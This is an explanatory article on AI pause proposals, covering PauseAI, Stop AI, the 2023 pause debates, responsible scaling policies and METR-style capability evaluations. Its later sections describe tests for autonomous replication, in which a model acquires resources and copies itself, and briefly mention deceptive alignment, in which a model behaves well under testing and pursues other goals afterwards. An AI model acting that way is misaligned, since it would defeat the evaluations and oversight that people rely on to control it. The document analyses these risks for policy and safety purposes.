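# Conditional and unconditional demands for an AI pause

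## What makes a demand for an AI pause conditional or unconditional?

Campaigners use "AI pause" to mean a halt to frontier training, which is the training of general-purpose AI systems more capable than those that exist now. Most proposals would leave existing chatbots running and would not restrict narrow software, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. Since 2023, the people who want such a halt have disagreed about what should trigger it. Some want governments to stop frontier training now. Others want rules that would let training continue until a system shows a particular dangerous ability, and would then force it to stop.

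The main reason for wanting a halt is the fear of losing control of future AI. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers in Britain, North America and Germany, argues that such a system could arrive before 2030, that nobody has a method for controlling it, and that it could cause human extinction no matter who built it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the campaign group PauseAI (2026) that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if the companies succeed, though this range is his own summary of expert opinion. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group that has blockaded company offices, also fears mass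 unemployment and the end of democracy. ControlAI deliberately focuses only on extinction because, as its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* explains, it does not want people merely to "vaguely dislike all AI".

### Compute, evaluations and scaling policies

A developer trains a large model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. That number is the model's training compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A legal limit stated in FLOP is a compute threshold. Lawmakers find such limits attractive because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could possibly mean as a rule, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a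 Pause* answered that most researchers regard training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a system is, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. (GPT-4 is the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and it remains the reference point for much of this debate.)

Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models. Stop AI acknowledges this, and its proposal starts with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, about what it believes GPT-4 used, then recommends lowering the limit to 10^12 as a precaution. The group likens the lower figure to the power of IBM's Watson, which won *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was rated at 80 teraFLOPS. But that rating measures operations per second, while the limit applies to total operations, so Watson would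 have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. The lower limit would leave room for little beyond classroom exercises, although Stop AI says it would allow some specialised tools.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do if it, or its user, tries. Testers give the model tasks that a dangerous system could do, such as breaking into a computer network or copying itself to other machines without help, and record how far it gets. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out.

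Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) build on such tests. In an RSP, a developer states which capabilities require which safeguards, and when it would stop until those safeguards are in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in 2023. The required safeguards might include security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model. A company that has its safeguards ready before its model reaches the relevant capability never has to stop. Supporters approve of this because it rewards the company for doing the safety work early. A company with an RSP may therefore not expect to pause, though readers of these policies have sometimes assumed that it does.

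### Trigger, release and reciprocity

An AI pause can have a condition for starting it, for ending it, or about what everyone else does. People who use "conditional" for all of these talk past each other.

A trigger condition is whatever must happen before a pause begins. In a conditional pause, or if-then pause, a system must first reach a stated threshold of capability or risk. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) has a trigger condition, and so would a law that ordered developers to stop once a model passed a test for, for example, copying itself across the internet. Supporters of an unconditional pause want it to start at once, whatever the latest test results. They may have to wait years for a parliament or a treaty conference to agree, but that delay is not a trigger condition because it is not part of their demand.

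Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, summarized the unconditional view as "You pause FIRST, then sort out the technical details." She was answering a critic who thought that campaigning for a pause was premature. The critic argued that decision-makers who agreed that advanced AI was too risky would still have to settle how near the danger was, how near it they should stop, how to enforce the stop and when to lift it. Since decision-makers did not yet agree even on the risk, the critic said, campaigners should first make the case that the risk was too high. Elmore replied that the demand for a pause now already includes the claim that the world is in too much danger today.

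Elmore's position is closer to the if-then position than it sounds. Supporters of triggers think developers should stop when the risk becomes too great, and Elmore thinks it already is. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the danger begins, and whether anyone can measure how close it is well enough to justify continuing in the meantime.

"Unconditional" describes only the start of a pause. PauseAI also sets a release condition, which is what must be shown before a pause ends. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a halt to the training of anything beyond GPT-4's level until people have learned how to make such systems safe and to "keep them under democratic control". A company that solved every technical problem but kept the resulting superintelligence for itself would not meet this condition, because PauseAI holds that no single company or country should control superintelligence.

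The pause would not stop all training. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* addresses the objection that researchers need to build AI systems to learn how to make them safe, and cites it as one reason for having a way to approve certain training runs during the pause. The "play button", the general resumption of frontier training, would still have to wait.

The wording of the demand has changed over the years, but its structure has not. PauseAI (2025) calls the pause "temporary". On a 2026 page of its site, the group demands a halt until the builders of the most dangerous systems "can prove, to independent evaluators, that they are safe". Ordinary marchers seem to want much the same thing. According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a 33-year-old at a Pause AI UK march called for an "immediate moratorium" on training the larger systems until people can do it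 safely. His demand has a release condition but no trigger condition.

Release conditions can be much looser or much stricter than this. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement against superintelligence that sets no dates. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. Scientific consensus is hard to reach even on much smaller questions, and the second requirement would let the public keep the prohibition in place whatever safety research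 showed.

### A pause and a permanent stop

A pause differs from a permanent stop in having a release condition, even if that condition is very demanding. Stop AI has called for a permanent stop, in which governments would shut down the development of general-purpose AI, destroy existing models, and never allow new ones. It argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than humans will stay safe forever, and that nobody should build one without such proof. It also wants a new American agency whose staff must believe that controlling such systems is impossible, so an official who came to think otherwise would no longer qualify for the job. By January 2026 Stop AI was describing its goal more narrowly, as a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence.

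PauseAI comes close to an unconditional demand in one respect. Its proposal says that the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, may have no solution, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. The 2025 version keeps this passage, a few paragraphs after the word "temporary". A PauseAI pause and a Stop AI ban might therefore look identical for a century, and would differ only once somebody produced a convincing solution. PauseAI would then have to consider whether its conditions had been met, while Stop AI has decided in advance that no solution could be convincing.

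### Pausing only if others do

The remaining kind of condition is reciprocity, where a developer or state promises to pause only if the others do too. This condition doesn't depend on what any model can do, so a company could accept either reciprocity or capability thresholds without accepting the other.

The protest group Stop the AI Race wants the chief executive of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", according to Robin Sloan, a writer who joined its march in San Francisco. SFist (2026) quotes the group's event page, which says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declared himself open to a "conditional pause". The condition there is other companies' behaviour, whereas in an argument about RSPs a "conditional pause" would depend on a test result.

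Reciprocity appeals to many of the people building AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among them that progress may soon need to slow down, and that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories want the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, which is not a demand for a pause, conditional or unconditional.

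It is less clear whether PauseAI's demand is conditional. Its proposal says that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", but the next paragraph says that the pause must be global because nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage for long if others carry on. Elmore says that every actor has a moral duty to stop advancing dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do, although a pause by everyone is the ideal. Speaking for herself, she also thinks a pause by one country would be better than none, because if the United States stopped, its competitors would lose the American research they now follow and imitate. On this reading, PauseAI wants a global pause but does not make anyone's duty to stop depend on it.

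### Where the main actors stand

The table sets out the positions as of late 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement in May, which La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* compares to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. ControlAI also wants states to act together. Its *Campaign Statement* urges Canada, for example, to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence.

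| Actor | Starts when | Ends when | Depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | At once | Developers know how to build the systems safely and under democratic control; possibly never | Countries should act now, but a lasting pause needs a treaty |
| Stop AI | At once | Never | No; the United States should stop first, and the goal is a global ban |
| MIRI | States bring an international agreement into force | Developers can build superintelligence safely | Yes, on other states |
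| ControlAI | Governments prohibit superintelligence, without waiting for a test | No release condition stated | The goal is a ban on everyone, everywhere |
| Future of Life Institute (2025 statement) | At once | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | No reciprocity condition stated |
| Stop the AI Race (demand on companies) | Every other major lab credibly agrees to pause | No release condition stated | Yes, entirely |
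| Supporters of RSPs | A model reaches a stated capability before the matching safeguards are ready | The safeguards are in place | No, in the 2023 design |

Groups' positions are less fixed than a table suggests. La Nación reports that by November 2026 Stop the AI Race was also asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* also lists the group as a partner in an October 20 walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", which includes no condition and no reference to other labs.

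The actors also differ in what they want to stop, which the columns don't show. PauseAI would halt training runs above a stated size, set at about the level of GPT-4. The leading developers passed that level long ago, so the rule would restrict them as soon as it took effect. ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement aim at superintelligence, which does not exist yet. A law that only banned superintelligence might not affect any current training run, and would start to restrict companies only as they approached superintelligence. Someone would then have to decide where the line is and how far short of it developers must stop. If lawmakers chose a low compute threshold, the ban would work much like PauseAI's immediate halt, whereas a capability test would make it an if-then pause.

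## How did the 2023 pause debates divide the people who wanted AI slowed?

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter was worded loosely enough that people who wanted quite different things could all sign it, which hid their existing disagreement for a while. By the end of October, some of them were accusing each other of helping the AI companies race.

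### The March letter

The institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the protocols.

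The letter sets no trigger condition, as its reply to OpenAI makes explicit. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast they increased their compute. OpenAI had in effect offered to accept restraint on an unspecified condition. The institute quoted OpenAI's sentence and answered, "We agree. That point is now."

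The letter is less clear about what would end the pause. It sets a minimum of six months but leaves open whether the pause should continue if the protocols are unfinished by then. In its FAQs of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the wider reforms it wanted, such as new regulators and tracking of large computing clusters, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

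Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's letter on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's newsletter listed Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, first. The total eventually passed 31,000. A few of the early names were false, because someone had shared the letter before its release and pranksters had added people who never signed. The institute admitted that the signatories did not all agree with the whole text, and said that this was fine. Six months later, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who often writes about AI risk, criticized the letter in *Pause For Thought* (2023) as a "watered-down compromise" that nobody really supported. He wrote that people with all sorts of views had signed it to show support for one of the positions it compromised between.

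None of the laboratories announced a pause, but the letter helped start a conversation about regulation. In the same week, a Washington group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to enact a global ethical framework for AI. Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act then published their own letter. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*, they thought progress had been "faster and more unpredictable" than expected and wanted preliminary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. Such rules could have accompanied a pause or replaced one.

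### Yudkowsky's essay and the founding of PauseAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the letter asked for far too little in seeking a six-month pause. In an essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he noted that researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could take at least half as long. He also thought that researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

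He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. He might have exempted systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but said he would drop that exception if it complicated matters. In the sentence that drew the most attention, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

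Much of the argument about the essay took place on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied to critics there that Yudkowsky was merely being frank about what it would mean to treat AI like nuclear proliferation. One reader feared that the essay would alienate people who took the risk seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another said that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20. One forum member showed the essay to friends outside the movement. One friend agreed that it would be wise to slow AI development drastically, while another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought. These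 reactions are weak evidence of public opinion, but most of the people predicting the public's reaction had less.

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May because, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, he could no longer ignore the existential risk from AI. The March letter inspired the group's name, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Its volunteers held their first protest on 23 May outside Microsoft's premises in Brussels. They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

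PauseAI also called for a pause but changed much of the rest of the letter's proposal. The institute had appealed to the laboratories first and to governments only if the laboratories failed. PauseAI (2023) argued in its press release that companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. A single government would also hesitate to go first, so the protesters asked governments, and the European Union in particular, to call an international summit. PauseAI also replaced the six-month period with a vague condition, asking for a halt until "we are sufficiently prepared".

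### The debate of September 2023

In September Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, organised a debate on the EA Forum about pausing AI. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts, most of which appeared between the 16th and the 25th. All the participants thought that AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but, as Alexander reported in his summary of the debate, they could not agree on what "pause" meant.

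The people who wanted AI slowed roughly agreed on how a pause would be enforced. Governments would ban models trained with more compute than GPT-4, track advanced chips, and refuse to export chips to countries that didn't join. They disagreed about whether this could work, whether it would help, and when it should begin and end.

Bensinger and Holly Elmore wanted a halt as soon as possible. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) wrote that the world needed a pause on large training runs, that it could not delay responding, and that countries and international corporations should agree on the pause together. His post depends heavily on the premise that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI in the near future, humanity will almost surely die. A reader who accepts this will not worry much that a pause might favour less careful developers.

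Elmore wrote about how to win a pause. Effective altruists were used to working quietly with companies and regulators, and many of them found protest embarrassing. She argued that they should take the case to the public, because most people in Western countries already disliked AI and could make themselves heard in a democracy. Later that month, she led a protest of about 25 people outside Meta's office in San Francisco. Forum readers gave her post 263 points, more than any other in the debate, though people upvote posts for being brave or well written as well as for being right.

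David Manheim and Thomas Larsen also thought the matter urgent, but wanted governments to build something that would last. Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) starts from the premise that nobody could monitor, much less enforce, an immediate, temporary pause. He also thought that a halt by a single company or country would not be credible and would give the least responsible developers an advantage, so he favoured a multilateral moratorium. In a later exchange he described his proposal as a pause that would begin in about two years and last until there was a treaty. He was willing to tie the start to evaluations instead, because he expected AI systems to show the remaining warning signs in less than two years. A conditional pause might well therefore begin before the one he had proposed.

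Larsen wanted to prevent anyone from building a system capable of causing a catastrophe. He proposed that governments should first be able to see what AI developers were doing, and should also have a way to slow development. Alexander grouped him with Manheim as someone who wanted to give regulators time to prepare.

Zach Stein-Perlman and an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory thought that a pause would be more useful later. Stein-Perlman, who examined which features make a pause helpful or harmful, worried that a pause might let Chinese laboratories catch up with the leaders. This concerned him mostly because he thought that a few leading laboratories on friendly terms could more easily avoid racing in the last stages of AI development. He also told Alexander that the United States might abandon a pause if it noticed China catching up. Developers would then exploit the overhang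 of chips and methods that had accumulated during the pause, and progress would jump. The anonymous researcher wanted a pause to start when evaluations showed that a model had become risky, rather than a ban on everything above GPT-4. The researcher also opposed campaigning for a pause among the public, arguing that laboratories under public pressure would choose safety work that looked good over work that was useful.

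Nora Belrose opposed any pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues that a global pause that achieved its supporters' aims would probably never happen, and that even if it did, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Belrose expected a partial pause to go badly too. The least cautious researchers would take jobs, perhaps remotely, with laboratories in countries that had not paused, and those countries' governments would invest heavily to get ahead while they could.

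Belrose also thought that a pause would hurt safety research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thought their theorising had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book of that period, had got some things right and had even described something like the direction that alignment research later took. If researchers can learn little without better models, most of the time gained by an early pause is wasted. But when Alexander asked alignment researchers, they told him that they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. He asked only a handful, but their answer weakens the case for delaying a pause, at least as things stood in 2023.

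Matthew Barnett was nearly as sceptical as Belrose, but his reason was that activists who pushed for a generic pause might unintentionally get an indefinite one, which he thought would probably do more harm than good. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he divided past moratoriums on technology into those that people lifted quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans. He considered a brief pause much less bad and was open to a licensing system.

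### What the participants learned from each other

Most of them published their position and did not debate it further. The exception was the discussion under Belrose's post, which grew to 167 comments. Gerald Monroe argued there that the history of nuclear weapons showed a pause was impossible, since many countries had built the bomb anyway. Manheim answered that arms treaties had kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, and that the world had also banned ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He later admitted that Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had claimed.

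Manheim drew two other conclusions, which Alexander quotes. He found the terms of the debate so misleading that many opponents were attacking something that supporters of a pause did not want. He also believed that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists would change their minds given evidence that a specific system was safe. If so, time and evidence should bring the two sides together.

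New evidence about alignment seems unlikely to end the disagreement. The anonymous researcher said that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would change nothing, because what mattered was whether a pause would improve on the alternative. Two people can expect the same level of danger and still disagree about whether researchers would use a halt well, or whether a government would ever lift it. The next model's test results will not settle those predictions.

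### Alexander's sorting of the proposals

Alexander tried to clear up the confusion by sorting the proposals into four kinds, not counting "no pause". The table restates them in terms of what would start and end each one.

| Proposal | Starts when | Ends when | Who leaned towards it in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | At once | A fixed period, such as six months, runs out | Nobody |
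| Surgical pause | Dangerous AI seems close | The leading developers' head start is almost used up | Stein-Perlman, the anonymous researcher |
| Regulatory pause | As soon as governments can arrange it | A regulator is ready to examine new models | Manheim, Larsen |
| Total stop | At once | Supporters differ: when it is safe, or never | Bensinger, Elmore |

Alexander read the March letter as calling for a simple pause, which the organisers could not find anyone to defend. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would stop nothing. If it did stop something, chips would keep improving during the pause, and the companies would then rush to use the better ones all at once. The most conscientious companies would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the others.

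A surgical pause is meant to avoid this through careful timing. Alignment researchers do better work when they can study more advanced models, so the best time to stop is just before the models become dangerous. The length depends on the competition. If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, Alexander suggests a pause of 1.9999 years. This proposal has a trigger condition, but its release condition is odd because the pause ends when the lead runs out, whether or not anybody has learned how to make the system safe. The anonymous researcher, whom Alexander cites under this heading, proposed a stricter version, in which the developer could resume only after showing sufficient evidence that the risk would not arise.

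The regulatory pause begins unconditionally and then becomes conditional. Development stops while governments set up an agency. It then resumes, but the agency evaluates the capabilities of each frontier model, and a model that fails cannot be developed further. Alexander expected such an agency to be far too cautious, like San Francisco's housing regulators, who rarely approve bad buildings because they rarely approve any buildings. He thought this much caution might be acceptable to someone who fears extinction.

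Supporters of a total stop would reply that even a cautious agency could be fooled. A sufficiently capable AI could behave well during testing and pursue other goals afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment, or it could be dangerous enough to do damage from inside the test environment. People who expect this see little value in a pause that starts or ends based on test results. Alexander granted the point but doubted that a total stop could last, because as training methods and chips improve, regulators must control smaller and smaller machines, from supercomputers towards laptops.

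He had another reason for disliking a permanent halt. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at more than 50 per cent. His opposition to a long halt depends heavily on the second figure, which has no model or data behind it. He ended up willing to consider a regulatory or a surgical pause.

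Elmore thought the scheme misdescribed her position. She wrote to Alexander that he had taken the distinction between a "mere pause" and a regulatory pause too much from the opponents. She said that people like her and PauseAI mostly wanted one long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or governments might put effective regulations in place. If alignment proved impossible, people would at least still be alive. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she recalled telling Alexander to list her under "stop", given his categories. She preferred the word "pause", though, and would give up campaigning for one if somebody solved the safety problem. Her complaint is fair, because Alexander sorted mainly on how much a proposal would halt and for how long, and so grouped people who would accept proof of safety with those whom no proof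 would satisfy.

She disliked the term "surgical pause" even more because it was "causing me a lot of problems", as people kept asking why she didn't just support one. She answered that nobody knew when the right moment would be, so pausing at the right moment was "not a policy proposal".

### The first responsible scaling policies

On 19 September, the day Barnett's post appeared, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to Alexander, OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had already said, "with varying levels of believability", that they would slow down when the time was right. An RSP was meant to make such a promise specific. Unlike the surgical pause, a halt under an RSP could end only once the developer's safeguards were ready, however close its rivals were.

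By October 2023, the dispute was less about whether to pause than about whether responsible scaling policies (RSPs) counted as a pause. On 12 October, Greg Colbourn posted a call on the EA Forum for a global stop to frontier development until there was a consensus that it was safe. Within days, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that RSPs were the right way to pause. On 25 October, the forum carried *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* by Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture. He and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused people who wanted a stop of hiding that view behind milder proposals such as RSPs. Two days later, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *We're Not Ready*, which he subtitled as thoughts on "pausing" (his quotation marks) and responsible scaling policies.

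The forum's readers gave Karnofsky's post 150 points and Leahy's minus five. Leahy probably lost some votes over the accusation of lying rather than over his policy views, and the readers had spent years trying to influence the companies from within. PauseAI's supporters were marching by then, and on 21 October they protested in several countries ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit.

An RSP has a trigger condition, so it is by definition a conditional pause. Elmore objected to what the company does before that condition is met. She told The Inside View safety people had become convinced that the way to do safety was to develop a system and then run evaluations on it. If developers went in small enough steps, they might catch a dangerous ability in time, but they would still have to build each system before anyone knew whether it was safe.

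## How would a pause triggered by a capability threshold work?

ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and renamed itself METR in December 2023, first defined the responsible scaling policy (RSP). According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer uses an RSP to state which capabilities it is "prepared to handle safely" with its current protections, and when it would be "too dangerous" to keep releasing models or making them more capable before those protections improve. The group thought that a good policy should also explain how the developer will test for early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

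ARC Evals published this definition a week after Anthropic released its policy, and revised the page a month later. *Responsible Scaling Policies* originally called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major AI catastrophes. The revised version says that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that RSPs are no substitute for regulation. In a note, the group explained that some readers had also worried that the page could be misread as offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause. Its staff held different views about pausing, but the group did not want its proposal used as an argument against a pause that would work.

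### From a danger to a trigger

Designing a trigger starts with deciding which disaster it should prevent. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) considered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It thought these could happen if people misused a model, or if a model began to act and spread on its own.

Developers want to pause before a disaster happens, so they look for an ability that a model would need to cause one. For the risk of a model spreading on its own, METR asked whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation. METR feared that criminals or hostile states might release models with this ability as computer worms, which could grow to millions of copies and might be impractical to shut down.

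Testers then turn the ability into tasks for a model to attempt in a controlled setting. They have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would do the same. Anthropic therefore counted any ability that somebody could bring out with further work costing less than 1 per cent of the original training. Refusing to help was not enough for a model to pass as harmless, since a little extra training can remove the refusals.

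The trigger has to be set below the danger point, because developers only find out how capable a model is when they test it. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the compute that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods. Effective compute rises when algorithms improve, whereas a fixed limit in FLOP lets through better and better models. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, in case new tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) had made an existing model more capable.

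It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model tested at 99 units falls just short of the trigger, and the company doesn't test it again until 396. The model is then far past the trigger but only two-thirds of the way to the danger point, so training can continue while the testers finish their work.

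This arithmetic assumes that the 600 figure is known. Nobody had built such a model in 2023, and Anthropic admitted that no test could put a firm upper limit on what a model can do. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly instead of growing steadily with compute, the buffer could be much smaller than it looked. A later version of Anthropic's policy used an easier task as the warning sign. Testers would check whether a model could do a wide range of software jobs that take 2 to 8 hours, to rule out that it could do AI research on its own.

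### Stopping and resuming

Meeting the trigger does not always stop training. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company already had the safeguards for the next level of danger, it would use them and continue training. If it didn't, it would pause training and work out how dangerous the model really was.

If this analysis showed that the test had been too cautious and the model was still well short of the danger point, Anthropic would write a better test, change its policy through a formal process, and resume training. If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay stopped until the company added the missing safeguards. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

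For the next level, the safeguards needed for training were mostly about security. The company had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorist groups could steal the weights, and significantly expensive even for a state to do so. Before release, leading experts also had to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying, and failing, to get dangerous help from the model. The company could therefore resume training long before it could sell the result. PauseAI demands democratic control, but a company could meet both conditions without asking anyone outside whether it should build the system.

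Letting a developer write a new test is useful but also creates an obvious loophole. In a protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) suggested that the right response to an early trigger would often be to pause and build better tests, because the existing ones were crude and might raise false alarms. It also warned that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wanted, and recommended that independent experts scrutinise any replacement.

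### Autonomous replication in numbers

The anonymous laboratory researcher in the September 2023 debate suggested stopping when a model could do 80 per cent of the subtasks of autonomous replication with 80 per cent reliability. Suppose that testers identify 20 subtasks, such as renting a server, copying a large file to it and getting the copied program to run, and give the model ten attempts at each. The developer must stop when the model succeeds at least eight times on each of at least 16 subtasks. If the model reaches that success rate on 5 subtasks at its first test, 11 after its effective compute has quadrupled, and 17 after another quadrupling, the developer continues after the first two tests and stops after the third.

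The testers would record the number of successes on each subtask and keep a transcript of every attempt. METR recommends reading the transcripts of imperfect runs, since the model may have failed because of a bug in the test. It also recommends letting the model use computing time worth at least twice what a human would cost for the same task, since a model that runs out of budget may still have the ability.

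Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's reliability precisely. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in the long run will succeed in eight or more of ten attempts only about two times in three. If it is exactly that reliable on 16 subtasks and always fails the other four, the testers will record a pass on all 16 only about once in 500 tests. The developer would almost certainly carry on with a model that had in fact met the trigger. METR's protocol avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer's safety case depends on being 95 per cent confident that the model is below the threshold, it must repeat the tests until it is that confident or treat the model as above the threshold. For a single subtask with ten attempts, this rule would let the developer say that the model was less than 80 per cent reliable only if it succeeded five times or fewer.

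The choice of 80 per cent is also fairly arbitrary. Anthropic's 2023 policy set its own line at 50 per cent success across a group of tasks. For Claude 3, according to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, the company set the line at a success rate of at least one in ten on half the tasks. The think tank complained that this was hard to translate into a level of risk for society, and the 80 per cent rule has the same problem. A model that did each of the 20 subtasks with 80 per cent reliability would complete the sequence without a mistake only about once in a hundred tries, which makes the trigger look very cautious. But if the model could notice its mistakes and try again, it might succeed most of the time.

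METR tried to replace pass marks with a continuous score. It sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to more than a week, with each level four times as long as the one before. Adding up the model's average success rate at each level gives L, and the model's "horizon" in hours is 4^L / 60. In one of METR's examples, a model always succeeds at the shortest tasks, half the time at tasks of a few hours and 10 per cent of the time at tasks of a day. Its L is about 3.3 and its horizon is 1.7 hours. METR thought that if a model's horizon was below one hour, even a further fourfold scale-up was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Such a score lets everyone see how quickly a developer is approaching the line.

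The anonymous researcher wanted evidence of safety before work resumed, and for autonomous replication that evidence would mostly be about security. METR thought the developer had to be able to stop people from stealing the weights, and perhaps stop the model from copying them out itself. In the longer run, the developer might instead show that the model was aligned and would not try to spread.

### Testing for help with weapons

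Researchers can test much of autonomous replication by letting a model try it inside a sealed computer system, but they can't test biological weapons that way. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) uses chemical and biological weapons to explain how a commitment could still work. He had helped develop the idea of RSPs, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

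Karnofsky's if-then commitments take the same form as an RSP, but a regulator could also enforce them. In his example, the danger is that a model could provide the expert advice that most would-be terrorists lack. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

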